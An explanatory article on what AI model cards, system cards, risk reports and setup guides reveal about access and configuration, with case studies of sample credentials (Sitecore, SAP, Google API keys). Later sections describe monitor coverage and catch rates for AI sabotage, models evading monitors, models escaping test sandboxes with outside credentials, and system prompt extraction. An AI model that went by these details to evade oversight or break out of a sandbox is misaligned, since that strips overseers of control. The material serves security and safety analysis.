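# What AI documentation reveals about access and configuration, and how to publish it safely

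## What do AI documents say about access and configuration, and who needs to know it?

AI documentation is the written material that companies and open-source projects publish about AI models and the software that runs them. Much of it describes how models behave, including what they can do, how they scored in tests and where they go wrong. The rest explains which network addresses to call, which passwords to set and which settings to choose. All of it reveals something about real systems, but a hundred-page safety assessment may contain nothing that would help a stranger log in, while one line of a sample settings file may contain a working password.

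An *access path* is any route by which a person or program can reach a running system, such as a web address, an account, a key or a vendor's own computing environment. A *configuration detail* is a fact about how a system is set up, such as its default settings, open ports (the numbered channels through which network traffic enters a machine), model identifiers or active safeguards.

### Six kinds of document

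A model card is a document about a trained model, including its uses, test results and limits. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers release a card of one or two pages with each model. Their template has nine sections, from basic facts (developer, date, version, licence) through intended uses and test results to ethical considerations and caveats. The card should help a wide range of readers, from engineers and policymakers to the people whom a model's decisions affect, judge whether the model suits a purpose. The template has no field for a network address or a login, but Mitchell and colleagues noted that some of the basic facts may be sensitive, and that developers should not have to reveal private information or proprietary training techniques to fill in a card.

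A system card describes a model together with its safeguards, tests and conditions of release. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), the idea came from Meta and rests on the argument that risk arises along the whole path from data to product. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), guidance from the US government telecommunications agency NTIA, similarly defines a system card as a disclosure about how an entire AI system, often several models working together, performs a task. The big AI developers now use the name for the long document they publish with a new model. The conditions of release in these documents can be specific. For example, Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for vetted customers, and explained in the system card who may access each. According to the essay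 *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*, a model card serves someone choosing a model to reuse, while a system card serves someone deciding whether to buy or deploy an assembled application.

Risk reports, a newer type of document, are a developer's periodic public assessments of the dangers of its models and the measures against them. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, whether or not it has released a model in the meantime. Staff experts draft the report, and the chief executive and a designated safety officer approve it. It must cover the threats considered, the evidence about each model's abilities, the protections in place, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Of these topics, the protections relate most closely to access. Anthropic's first report under this policy has a part on the security of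 its model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) and, just before it, an appendix in which the company redacted everything except the title.

The other three documents are for people who need to use or install software. Developers use an API reference to learn how to send requests to a system and prove who they are. An API, or application programming interface, lets one program call another. The company that runs the service writes the reference. A setup guide is written by the makers of a piece of software for whoever installs it. LiteLLM's *Quickstart*, for example, takes the installer of an AI gateway from a start command to a first working request in six steps. The example configuration file ships with the code and lists settings with sample values, which an installer copies and then either edits or leaves unchanged. Its purpose is to get the software running, and few people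 think of it as documentation.

### How a request gets in

A *credential* is a secret that proves the right to enter, such as a password, an API key or a signing key. An *endpoint* is a network address at which a program accepts requests. Endpoints are often public, which is usually fine. Anthropic's *API overview*, for example, opens with the address of the Claude service, but a caller also needs an account and a credential.

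The most common credential for an AI service is the API key, a long string that the caller attaches to every request. OpenAI and Anthropic both accept it as a "bearer" credential, so anyone who has the key can use it, including someone who stole it. This is why Anthropic's *Authentication* tells developers to keep keys out of web pages, where any visitor can read them in the page's code. Anthropic's customers can set a key to expire in as little as three hours or not at all. As an alternative to long-lived keys, both companies let a program prove its identity to a service that its owner already trusts, such as a cloud provider, and receive a short-lived token.

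Many organisations use an *AI gateway*, software that passes requests from their applications to several model providers and stores the keys for them. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) names OpenRouter, LiteLLM, Cloudflare AI Gateway and Portkey as examples. In *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale*, PayPal engineers Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues (2026) write that without a gateway, every application holds its own copy of every vendor's key, and nobody can replace or cancel the keys from one place. As of September 2026, their gateway served more than 12,000 developers and more than 100 models.

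In an invented example, an insurer called Tarnbrook gives its claims handlers an assistant that runs on Alder 2, a model from a developer called Fenwick. Tarnbrook reaches Fenwick through Sluice, a gateway product installed on Tarnbrook's own server. When a claims handler asks the assistant to summarise a file, the assistant sends the request to Sluice's endpoint with a credential that Sluice issued. If Sluice works as PayPal's gateway does, it first checks that credential, then reads which model the request names and checks whether the caller may use it. It then fetches Tarnbrook's Fenwick key from storage, checks the caller's rate and spending limits, attaches the key and forwards the request. Fenwick authenticates Sluice, and the answer returns to the assistant through Sluice, which records the usage.

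So a single question involves two credentials, and the claims handler sees neither. At PayPal, the gateway never returns the vendor's key to the application, and its registry of models holds only the names of secrets, so reading the registry doesn't reveal the keys. But this arrangement concentrates risk in the gateway. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a gateway ends the caller's encrypted connection and opens a new one to the provider, so the whole conversation is readable inside the gateway.

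The *master key*, the gateway's administrator credential, ranks above both of these credentials. LiteLLM's master key authorises every management action and, by default, is also the password to the administration page. Administrators use it to issue "virtual keys" to applications and colleagues, each with its own budget, rate limit and list of permitted models. Stealing the master key therefore gives a thief control of the whole gateway, not just the access that one virtual key allows. LiteLLM can also run without a database, in which case the master key is the only credential and has no budget of its own.

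### Four kinds of detail

A sentence in any of these documents can reveal where a system is, how users prove they are allowed in, how the system is set up, or how its owner protects it. Addresses and ports show where it is. Set-up details include software versions, model identifiers and default settings, while protections include filters, rate limits, monitoring and rules about who may have the less restricted version of a model. The categories overlap slightly, since a port number is a configuration detail that also helps to locate a system.

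A document can explain the method for using a credential, or it can contain the credential's value. Every API reference has to explain the method, such as which request header the key goes in. This is harmless, because knowing where a key goes doesn't give anyone a key. The value of a live credential is sensitive, and in principle no published document needs to contain it. Values turn up in setup guides and example files because their writers want to show what a filled-in line looks like.

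Here is Tarnbrook's assistant as each document would cover it.

| Document | Writer | What a reader would find | Kind of detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Fenwick | Alder 2's version and release date; good at summarising letters, poor at handwriting; unsuitable for final decisions on claims | Set-up (the version) |
| System card | Fenwick | Alder 2 comes with a filter against requests for help with fraud; vetted researchers can get it without the filter; testers beat the filter in 2% of attempts | Guarding |
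| Risk report | Fenwick | Fenwick rates the overall risk as low; it logs all staff access to the weights; it has redacted a paragraph on how it monitors misuse | Guarding |
| API reference | Fenwick | The public endpoint; the model's identifier; the header that carries the key; a limit of 500 requests a minute | Where, proof (method), set-up, guarding |
| Setup guide | Makers of Sluice | Sluice listens on a fixed port; the administrator logs in with the master key, then pastes in a Fenwick key | Where, proof (method), set-up |
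| Example configuration file | Makers of Sluice | The port; an entry for Alder 2; a master-key line with a sample value already in it | Where, proof (a value), set-up |

Tarnbrook didn't write these documents and isn't named in them, but the setup guide and the example file accurately describe its server wherever its staff kept the supplied settings. An outsider can learn some general facts about Sluice from the example file, and also the administrator's password if the staff kept the sample master key. How much a document reveals can therefore depend on what a stranger does after it is published, which makes the risk hard for the writer to see. The same is true of a *default credential*, which ships with a product and is the same in every installation until someone changes it. The sample key in Sluice's file is instead an *example credential*, which works only if an operator copies it.

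### The readers

Operators, who install and run the system, need the most detail. They must know exactly which ports are open, which credentials have administrator powers and which default settings are unsafe, because they will not change a default they don't know about. Customers who call a service run by someone else need only the endpoint, the authentication method, the limits and enough about the safeguards to judge whether to rely on them.

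Safety researchers need to know how a model is set up and guarded because test results depend on both. Anthropic (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on politically paired questions in two settings. Through the API, with no added instructions, the model acknowledged other points of view 41.4% of the time. On the company's website, where standing instructions tell it to be even-handed, the figure was 60.2%. A researcher who had only one of these figures, without the configuration behind it, would misjudge the model. Researchers can be given this information without publishing any credentials.

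Regulators want much the same facts and can receive some of them privately. NTIA recommends sharing some information with everyone and limiting sensitive information to groups trusted to protect it, including government. Attackers need only an address and a working credential, not the test results.

AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little supervision, now read manuals as well. GitBook (2026), which hosts documentation, reported that AI's share of its documentation traffic rose from below 10% in January 2025 to about 41% that December, and that agents alone made up the majority by the spring of 2026. Mintlify (2026), another documentation host, measured a rise in the share from 15.2% at the start of the year to about 67%. The upward trend is clear enough, although both firms sell to people who want agents to read their pages, and Mintlify concedes that an agent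 can raise the count just by fetching pages differently.

How agents use the manuals is less clear. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that 60.5% of agents' interactions with documentation involved files that exist because of agents, such as instruction files and the agents' own working notes. Agents almost never went straight from reading a document to editing code (probability 0.002). But such agents do read code repositories and run commands without a person approving each step. An agent told to "get the gateway running" could copy the sample master key from the repository's example configuration file into a live system without a person having looked at that line.

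Readers with such different aims use the same documents, so information published for one reaches the others. Sidhpurwala and colleagues, who work on product security at the software company Red Hat, want system cards to cover the gateway, authentication, logging and rate limits, which most cards leave out. To address the worry that attackers could use such a card as a roadmap, they propose the rule "open design and closed exploit details". The rule works well for a filter's exact threshold or a prompt that beats it, which a developer can withhold with little loss to honest readers. It is much harder to apply to Tarnbrook. If the insurer publishes a system card that names Sluice as its gateway, customers can check whether Sluice has known flaws, but strangers also learn which manual to open. That manual contains the instruction "Log in with the sample master key, then replace it." The instruction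 helps operators secure their installations, but it also lets a stranger log in to any installation where nobody has replaced the key.

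## How much do published system cards and model cards reveal?

System cards for commercially hosted models reveal a good deal about how developers protect those models, but very little that would help an outsider gain unauthorized access. A developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI runs the service its card describes and checks a credential on every request, so it has no reason to publish one in the card. The more revealing passages cover who can get a less restricted version of a model, what the filters block and how much activity the developer monitors.

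Four documents show how far the disclosure goes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out two days apart in September. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from February, covers all of the company's models. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is now mainly of historical interest, but it explains what kinds of material the company removed. The table gives one or two examples of each kind of detail, so a document missing from a row may still contain that kind of detail.

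| Detail | Example of what the developer publishes | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Model identifiers | Product names for two configurations of one model | Anthropic, Fable 5.1 card |
| Places of availability | Anthropic's own service, three commercial cloud platforms and two classified clouds | Anthropic, Risk Report |
| Settings | A stricter refusal setting for users flagged as potentially high risk | OpenAI, Astra card |
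| System prompt | The effect of the website's safety instructions on test results | Anthropic, Fable 5.1 card |
| Safeguard design | Filters that act in real time, backed by slower ones that look for attacks afterwards | Anthropic, 2025 safeguards report |
| Blocking thresholds | A description in words: a wide margin that also blocks some harmless requests | Anthropic, Fable 5.1 card |
| Monitoring coverage | All outside use of Astra that involves tools | OpenAI, Astra card |
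| Test set-up | Whether a test ran with or without the production safeguards | Anthropic, Fable 5.1 card; OpenAI, Astra card |
| Security controls | Ten measures that protect model weights | Anthropic, Risk Report |

The information in this table would not let a stranger get a request accepted. The list of cloud platforms comes closest to an access path, but each platform requires its own account.

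### Names, places and versions

The cards use product names, whereas an API reference gives the exact identifier that a program must send. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) uses lower-case labels such as "gpt-5.2-thinking", which look more like identifiers, but OpenAI introduces them only as names for use in the card. Publishing an exact identifier would do little harm, because it specifies which model the caller wants and the service still checks who is calling.

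The last appendix of the Risk Report lists where Anthropic serves its models. The main commercial models run on Anthropic's own service and on Bedrock, Vertex and Azure, the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Claude Gov, a version trained to refuse fewer national security requests, runs in two Amazon clouds for secret and top secret work. Its users need at least a Secret clearance and must work from accredited networks. Anthropic also disclosed that it did not monitor their use. Anyone assessing the risk of misuse would want to know that, because monitoring is one of the usual safeguards. The disclosure is of little use to an outsider without a clearance and access to an accredited network.

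Developers also specify who may use the less restricted version of a model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) directs organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to two verification programmes. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that any Claude Enterprise customer can also use Mythos through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws, without joining the cybersecurity programme. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's plan for its newest model. At launch, only a small group that OpenAI approves separately, under the name Daybreak Red, would get a version with fewer cybersecurity refusals.

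A thief could learn from these passages that a vetted customer's API key is worth more than an ordinary one, because it gives access to a model with fewer filters. Anthropic had anticipated this by 2025. It vetted exempt customers by hand, including their information security practices, and hired threat intelligence firms to look for leaked API keys, particularly markets in keys from exempt organisations. A description of the programme doesn't give anyone a key, so the danger lies in how customers protect theirs.

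### What the filters block

The filters in front of these models are classifiers, models that read requests and answers and block those in forbidden categories. Developers publish the categories openly. Help Net Security lists penetration testing (attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses), exploit generation and most biology research among the tasks that Fable 5.2 blocks. After a block, an older model answers instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. Honest customers need this configuration detail because they might otherwise mistake an older model's answer for Fable's.

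The exact cutoff is more sensitive. A classifier typically scores each exchange and blocks it if the score passes a cutoff, so an attacker who knew the cutoff and could see the scores could adjust a request until it just got through. Anthropic describes its choice of cutoff in words. In the summary of the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin because of the model's greater cyber abilities, and that some harmless requests will fail as a result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Opus 5.5, describes a similar margin as temporary while the company works to reduce false alarms.

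The numbers Anthropic does give are relative. In early testing, Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, with a drop of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. Customers can expect fewer interruptions from these figures, while attackers learn that what gets blocked has changed, but not exactly what is still blocked.

The 2025 safeguards report gives much more detail on how hard the filters were to beat. Anthropic ran a public contest against an earlier version of its classifiers, in which red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who got past the filters on the first question, only four did so on all eight. Each of those four needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and the average was 50. Anthropic used that average to calculate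 that its top reward of $26,000 came to $520 an hour.

Anthropic also disclosed a reason to discount these results. The classifiers it put into production were smaller than the ones in the contest and tuned to raise fewer false alarms, so they might have been easier to beat. This disclosure could give an attacker some encouragement, but it doesn't include a working attack. Without it, a regulator or customer would overestimate the protection.

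### How the tests ran

System cards often state which safeguards were running when the developer tested a model. OpenAI ran its main tests of harmful requests and its tests of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) on Astra without the additional safeguards it uses in production, so the failure rates describe the model alone. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 to measure underlying ability and Fable 5.1 to match what the public would get, and it notes which one it used.

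The Opus 5.5 card reports that, in tests of coding and computer use, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated. These tests left out the extra production safeguards, and a reader who missed that detail could easily find the result more alarming than it is.

Small errors in these details can change what a result means, and developers correct some of them. Two days after releasing an earlier pair of models in June 2026, Anthropic corrected several figures that were labeled Mythos instead of Fable. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 also changes the effort level at which Fable did best on one test from "max" to "high". OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of health-related tests, after finding that it had misconfigured the evaluation. The model version also matters. According to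 thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the outside evaluator METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the model Anthropic released.

None of this gives an outsider access, since a test environment is usually separate from the service that customers use. But publishing descriptions of tests could make those tests less informative if future models learn from them. Anthropic tested more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox (an environment meant to confine a program) that it had deliberately weakened, and the model could solve most of them only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. The 5.2 models also said they suspected they were being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. These results don't show that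 publication caused the suspicion, and a model could learn to recognise a test in many other ways.

### What Anthropic publishes about monitoring

The Risk Report names a safeguard and also gives figures for how it works. This part of the report covers sabotage, in which an AI system inside Anthropic tampers with the company's research, code or decisions. Anthropic's employees heavily use Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. It usually asks users before running a command that is not on their approved list. Anthropic considers this check weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant. Users almost never see a malicious command, so they grow careless, and most have switched on automatic approval for code changes and simple commands.

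Anthropic also has another model supervise the work. For more than 90% of employees, the supervisor runs on at least 10% of code edits and commands, and it raises about 10,000 flags a week. A classifier discards common false alarms, and a separate model summarises the rest. A researcher reads the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week.

In a pilot test on staged sabotage attempts, the supervisor caught 91% of 187 attempts in the largest set, 98% of 46 in another, and all 37 in a third. It also caught all five in a set that staff had made by editing real sessions. Anthropic did not test the classifier that discards false alarms, and that classifier could also discard correct flags.

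An outsider can use these figures to estimate roughly how much sabotage the supervisor would catch. If it saw exactly a tenth of all actions and recognised 91% of the harmful ones it saw, it would catch about 9% of isolated acts of sabotage. The real share should be higher, because the supervisor reads everything that led up to each action it samples. A safety researcher needs numbers like these to judge whether the monitoring is adequate, but they would also be useful to a saboteur, which in this case is an AI system that may be able to read a public report.

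The figures are for February 2026, and both the models and the assessment have changed since. In its September card, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low, citing uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

OpenAI reports wider coverage. It monitors every use of Astra that involves tools, inside and outside the company, for signs that the model is acting against instructions or safety rules. The internal system alerts people who can stop the work. Monitoring every such use doesn't guarantee that OpenAI catches every problem. It says Astra could sometimes evade the internal monitors when testers told it to try, and was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. As thezvi notes, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading some of these checks.

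### Model weights and the missing appendix

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's filters, so weight security is one of the most sensitive subjects in these documents. Anthropic nevertheless lists ten controls. It limits how fast data can leave sensitive environments, so that copying several terabytes of weights takes longer and is easier to notice. A second employee must approve each access request. Staff log in with hardware security keys from company-managed devices that run only approved software. The remaining controls restrict where weights can be stored, separate networks from one another, collect logs centrally, make privileged users log in again every hour, and reject requests from unapproved networks.

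The last two measures are meant to make stolen credentials less useful. A stolen credential for Anthropic's sensitive systems should expire within an hour and should not work from the thief's own computer. Publishing these measures doesn't weaken them much. Anthropic discloses the one-hour limit but not the transfer rate it allows or the networks it approves, and an attacker would have trouble planning a theft around the details it does publish.

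The company also states that its programme aims to protect the weights against most non-state attackers, including criminal groups and corporate spies, but not against sophisticated insiders or states that can develop novel attacks. This admits a weakness, but a government needs the information to decide whether a model is safe from a rival state.

Anthropic redacted all of Appendix 7.7 and explained this only in a footnote citing public safety, so readers can't tell what the appendix covered. A similar footnote beside the two-person approval rule shows that Anthropic removed something there too. A passage on security monitoring refers to Appendix 7.12, but the published appendices stop at 7.9. The reference may just be left over from an earlier numbering, since the matching material on weight security is in 7.8.

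The 2025 safeguards report was a little more informative about its omissions. Anthropic said the internal version had more detail on three kinds of sensitive content: proprietary company information, information that could help attackers, and preliminary analyses it was still refining. Only the second is sensitive for security reasons. A company might remove the other two to protect its business or to avoid publishing a conclusion too early, and a reader who sees only a gap can't tell which reason applied.

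### System prompts

A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a model receives before a user's first message. In tests on Anthropic's website, the safety instructions in the system prompt helped Mythos 5.1 handle harmful requests better, both in single exchanges and in longer conversations.

Companies can't count on keeping system prompts secret, since users may be able to extract them from the model. In November 2026 an outsider known as Pliny posted a system prompt for Fable 5.2, which thezvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, puts at 950,000 characters. A prompt may reveal which tools a model can use and how the developer wants it to behave, but anyone who reads it still needs a credential to use the service, unless the prompt itself contains a password or key. Operators should treat anything they put in a prompt as potentially public.

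### When a card is also a manual

API references reveal more about access than system cards do, because they have to give the address and the authentication method. But someone who has read both documents for a hosted model still can't call its API without a key.

The card for an *open-weight* model, whose weights anyone can download, may also serve as a setup guide. Readers have to run the model themselves, so the publisher may include a command that starts a server. The two most important details in that command are whether the server requires a key and whether it accepts requests from the wider network or only from the same machine.

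Suppose Tarnbrook, the invented insurer, tries out an open-weight model on a rented server. An engineer copies the start command from the model's card. The command sets no key, the server software doesn't require one, and the server accepts connections from anywhere on the network. If no firewall blocks the port, anyone who finds the address can use the model at Tarnbrook's expense. The card's instructions created this access by leaving out a step, and a search for leaked secrets would miss the problem because the card contained no credential.

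The expectation that system cards rarely contain usable access details therefore holds for the hosted models here, and the same reason should apply to other hosted services. Fenwick, the invented developer, can publish pages about its filters and still control every key to its service. The expectation doesn't extend to every document with "card" in the title, because once a document tells readers how to start their own server, its author no longer controls who has access.

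## How does a password printed in a manual become a working key?

A sample value becomes a working key when an operator copies it into a real system and the software accepts it. This can happen in ordinary use, since guide writers want their examples to run and operators copy them to get their systems running.

Tarnbrook's gateway, Sluice, comes with an example configuration file that contains a sample master key. A Tarnbrook engineer copies the file, starts the gateway, logs in with the sample master key and pastes in the company's Fenwick key. An invented Fenwick key would have failed on the first request, because Fenwick checks each key against its own records. But only Tarnbrook's own copy of Sluice checks the master key, and it compares what a caller presents with the value in the copied file, so the sample key works.

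That difference largely determines which examples are dangerous. A made-up value for a key that another company issues is harmless because it fails until the operator replaces it. Google's Gemini guide, for example, shows a placeholder in capital letters where the key goes, and a developer who leaves it there gets an error. But a made-up value for a secret the operator chooses, such as an administrator password or a signing key, can work immediately, so no error prompts the operator to change it. Sluice's manual includes the words "then replace it", but by the time the engineer reaches them, the gateway is running and there is other work to do.

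The harm is still small, because the gateway can be reached only from the office network. Some months later, a colleague who has never opened the configuration file connects the gateway to the internet so that claims handlers can work from home. Now a stranger who finds the address can look up the master key in Sluice's public code repository. The writer, the engineer and the colleague each took a step that made sense given what they knew, but none of them saw the other two steps.

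### Four variants

Operators can end up with a known secret, or none, in four ways.

A default credential works without any action by the operator, and sometimes a vendor's own tool inserts it. A 2026 flaw report on the search software Apache Solr described fixed credentials that came from Solr's tool for turning on authentication, which operators ran to make their systems safer. SAP published a support note about the flaw because customers had asked whether it affected SAP's online shop software, which it did not.

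A customer that copies an example credential, as Tarnbrook's engineer did, is using a secret that anyone can look up. Another customer running the same version of the same product may have a secret of its own.

A sample account is a demonstration login that remains after setup. Even if the operator chooses a strong password for every account the staff use, the sample account may still work with the password printed in the help pages. Since nobody logs in with it, staff can easily forget it exists.

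Finally, if the software doesn't require a secret, the operator may not set one. This happened when Tarnbrook's engineer followed a model card to start the open-weight model.

### The Sitecore signing key

Sitecore sells software that companies use to run their websites. Its deployment guides from 2017 and earlier included a sample "machine key", a pair of secrets that a website built on Microsoft's ASP.NET framework uses to protect data it sends out and later gets back. Some customers copied the sample key to live servers. In September 2025, Joven, Fleischer and colleagues reported in *ViewState Deserialization Zero-Day Vulnerability in Sitecore Products (CVE-2025-53690)* that an attacker had used the sample key to run code on a customer's internet-facing server. They investigated the break-in for Mandiant, Google's incident response firm.

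The key was enough by itself because the server relies on it to detect tampering. ASP.NET stores the state of a page in a hidden field on that page, and the visitor's browser sends the field back with the next click. In between, the data sits on the visitor's computer, where the visitor can alter it. Before sending the page, the server runs the data and the secret key through a formula that produces a short code, and attaches the code to the data. When the data comes back, the server repeats the calculation. If the visitor has changed even one character, the result no longer matches the code, and the server rejects the data.

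The server sends data *m* with a code *t* = MAC(*k*, *m*), where *k* is the key and MAC stands for message authentication code. It later accepts any pair of *m* and *t* that satisfies the equation. Someone without *k* has no practical way to find the right *t* for data of their own choosing, while someone with *k* can calculate it instantly. A matching code therefore shows only that whoever produced it knew the key, which is as good as proof that the data came from the server as long as no one else has *k*. Once *k* is in a public manual, a matching code no longer shows where the data came from, and as Mandiant's investigators point out, the application can no longer distinguish legitimate data from malicious data.

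ASP.NET also rebuilds program objects from the data, a process called deserialization. An attacker can construct the data so that this process runs the attacker's own code. The sample key was therefore more useful to an attacker than most passwords, because it gave control of a program on the server without any account or login.

From there the attacker copied the website's configuration files, created administrator accounts and moved on to other machines in the network. Mandiant interrupted the attack soon after starting its response, so it never saw the later stages.

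The lists of affected versions differ slightly. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-53690* (2025), rates the flaw 9.0 out of 10 and lists two products, Experience Manager and Experience Platform, up to version 9.0. An alert from the Irish government's cybersecurity centre, NCSC Ireland's *Zero Day Vulnerability in Sitecore Products* (2025), adds all known versions of two more, Experience Commerce and Managed Cloud. According to CyberScoop's *Sitecore zero-day vulnerability springs up from exposed machine key*, Sitecore warned that every version of three products might be affected if customers ran several instances with a fixed key they managed themselves.

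Joven and colleagues describe the affected group as customers who deployed *any* version of several products with the sample key. An operator who looks only at the version number could wrongly conclude that a newer installation is safe. The operator has to check whether the configuration file contains the sample key.

Sitecore's mention of several instances also helps explain why people copied the key. A single server can generate its own machine key and store it out of sight. But when several servers share one website, any of them may receive data that another sent out, so they all need the same key. Microsoft's *Code injection attacks using publicly disclosed ASP.NET machine keys* (2025) describes this as a standard reason for writing a fixed key into the configuration. An administrator who has to enter the key by hand, and has a guide open that contains a suitable one, can easily copy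 it.

Ryan Dewhurst of the security firm watchTowr told CyberScoop that both sides were at fault, since users should know not to copy a public key and Sitecore should have warned them adequately. That seems fair, but Sitecore's failure was easier to prevent because one change could remove the problem for all future customers. Sitecore has now made that change, so new deployments generate a unique key automatically. It also notified the customers it knew were affected. Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck, another security firm, concluded that attackers "definitely read product docs".

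Nobody has published a count of the victims. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 4 September 2025 and gave federal agencies three weeks to fix it. In January 2026, Cisco Talos' *UAT-8837* described a group that had used the flaw to get into its targets and that concentrates on critical infrastructure in North America. Talos links the group to China with medium confidence. *Critical Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in Sitecore Products* (2026), from California's cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, calls the group state-sponsored without that qualification and adds that scripts for exploiting the flaw were circulating publicly.

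Sitecore's sample was one of many machine keys in public view. In February 2025, seven months before Mandiant's report, Microsoft had counted more than 3,000 publicly disclosed machine keys that would work in this kind of attack. It began looking for such keys after an unidentified attacker used one in December 2024, and it found that developers had been copying keys from documentation and code repositories. Many earlier attacks used stolen keys, often for sale on criminal forums. Microsoft considers the public keys potentially more dangerous because they appear in several repositories and developers may have put them into their own code unchanged. The number of servers at risk is hard to infer from Microsoft's count, because some of the keys may protect nothing while others may each be in use at many companies.

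### The SAP sample account

In July 2026, SAP disclosed that installations of Commerce Cloud, its software for online shops, could still contain a sample "OAuth2 client", which is an account for a program instead of a person. The program presents a name and a secret, receives a temporary token, and attaches it to later requests. The sample client and its credentials came from a configuration example in SAP's help pages.

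If the shop's operator left the client in place, an outsider could use the published credentials to get a valid token, then read and change data through some of the product's APIs. *CVE-2026-44761* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, rates the severity 9.1 out of 10. SAP offered a workaround on the day of the disclosure, according to SecurityBridge's *SAP Note 3753495* (2026). In late November, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-44761* (2026) still listed no reports of exploitation, but cautioned that this isn't evidence of safety. Attackers are known to have used Sitecore's published key, by contrast, to get into real organisations.

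A worse flaw in the same product, with the maximum severity score of 10.0, followed four weeks after that disclosure. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-58231* (2026) describes how an attacker could abuse a default authentication client together with weak input checks and possibly run code.

Flaws that begin in documentation are hard to count because public records don't classify them consistently. SAP filed the July flaw under "Use of Default Credentials", according to the copy of the record in Glexia's *Insecure Sample Credentials in SAP Commerce Cloud* (2026). The Sitecore flaw is filed under "Deserialization of Untrusted Data", which describes what an attacker does with the key but doesn't show that the key came from a manual. A search by category for default credentials would find the SAP flaw and miss Sitecore's, even though both started with a sample value in the vendor's documentation.

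### How correct advice became unsafe

Sitecore and SAP published values that were never safe to use in a live system. Google's mistake was different because its advice was reasonable at the time.

A Google Cloud API key originally identified a customer's project for billing, a bit like an account number. Google told developers in its Maps documentation to paste the key into a web page's code, where any visitor can read it. It also stated in a security checklist for Firebase, its toolkit for building apps, that API keys are not secrets. Google then launched the Gemini API, which gives programs access to its AI models, and made it accept the same keys.

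In *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* (February 2026), Joe Leon of Truffle Security, a company that makes tools for finding leaked secrets, describes how a key published on a website can later become a security risk. A developer creates a key for a map and publishes it on a website, as instructed. Years later, someone else at the company switches on the Gemini API in the same Google Cloud project, perhaps for an internal experiment. The old key, still in the website's code, now also works for Gemini, so a stranger could use it to read files the company has uploaded and run up charges on its account. Google sent no notice that the key had gained this access.

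Leon searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and found 2,863 live keys with this problem. Their owners included major financial institutions, security companies and Google. One key had been on a Google product's public website since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed, and Leon's team used it to get a list of models from Gemini. Google first replied that the behaviour was intended, then reclassified the report as a bug in December 2025 after the team sent examples from Google's own sites.

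The evidence of financial damage comes mostly from victims' own accounts. The Hacker News' *Thousands of Public Google Cloud API Keys Exposed with Gemini Access* (2026) reports a Reddit user's claim that a stolen key led to $82,314 in charges over two days, on an account that normally cost $180 a month. At the time, nobody had confirmed that attackers were exploiting the flaw Leon described. The evidence that private data was accessible is firmer. The security firm CloudSEK examined 10,000 Android apps and found 32 live keys in 22 of them, with a combined total of more than 500 million installs. With a key from an English-learning app, its researchers could access audio recordings users had uploaded, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google API Keys Quietly Gain Access to Gemini on Android Devices*.

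Developers could have restricted each key to a single service, and Google's console did display a warning about unauthorised use. But new keys were unrestricted by default, and a careful developer who went back to the documentation would have found the old reassurance that keys are not secrets. PPC Land's *Google API keys hiding in plain sight now unlock Gemini AI* (2026) blames Google for changing the rules without telling anyone, and that is hard to dispute. The statement that a key is not a secret covers every service that accepts the key, including services that don't exist yet. Whoever wrote the Maps instructions couldn't have known about Gemini, but the team that launched Gemini could have known what developers had been told.

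Google has since changed the design. The Gemini API began rejecting unrestricted keys of the old type on 19 June 2026, and Google set September 2026 as the date to reject all old-type keys, according to Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026). The new keys work only with Gemini by default. In its current guide, Google tells developers to treat a Gemini key like a password and never to put one in a web page or mobile app.

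### Coding assistants and AI tools

Language models now do some of the copying. Invicti's *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025) reports on 20,656 web applications that a researcher generated with a range of models. Although the researcher asked for production-ready code, many of the applications had fixed secrets in their configuration files. Each model tended to reuse its own small set of secrets. One value, common in the output of several models, appeared in 1,182 applications, nearly 6% of the total.

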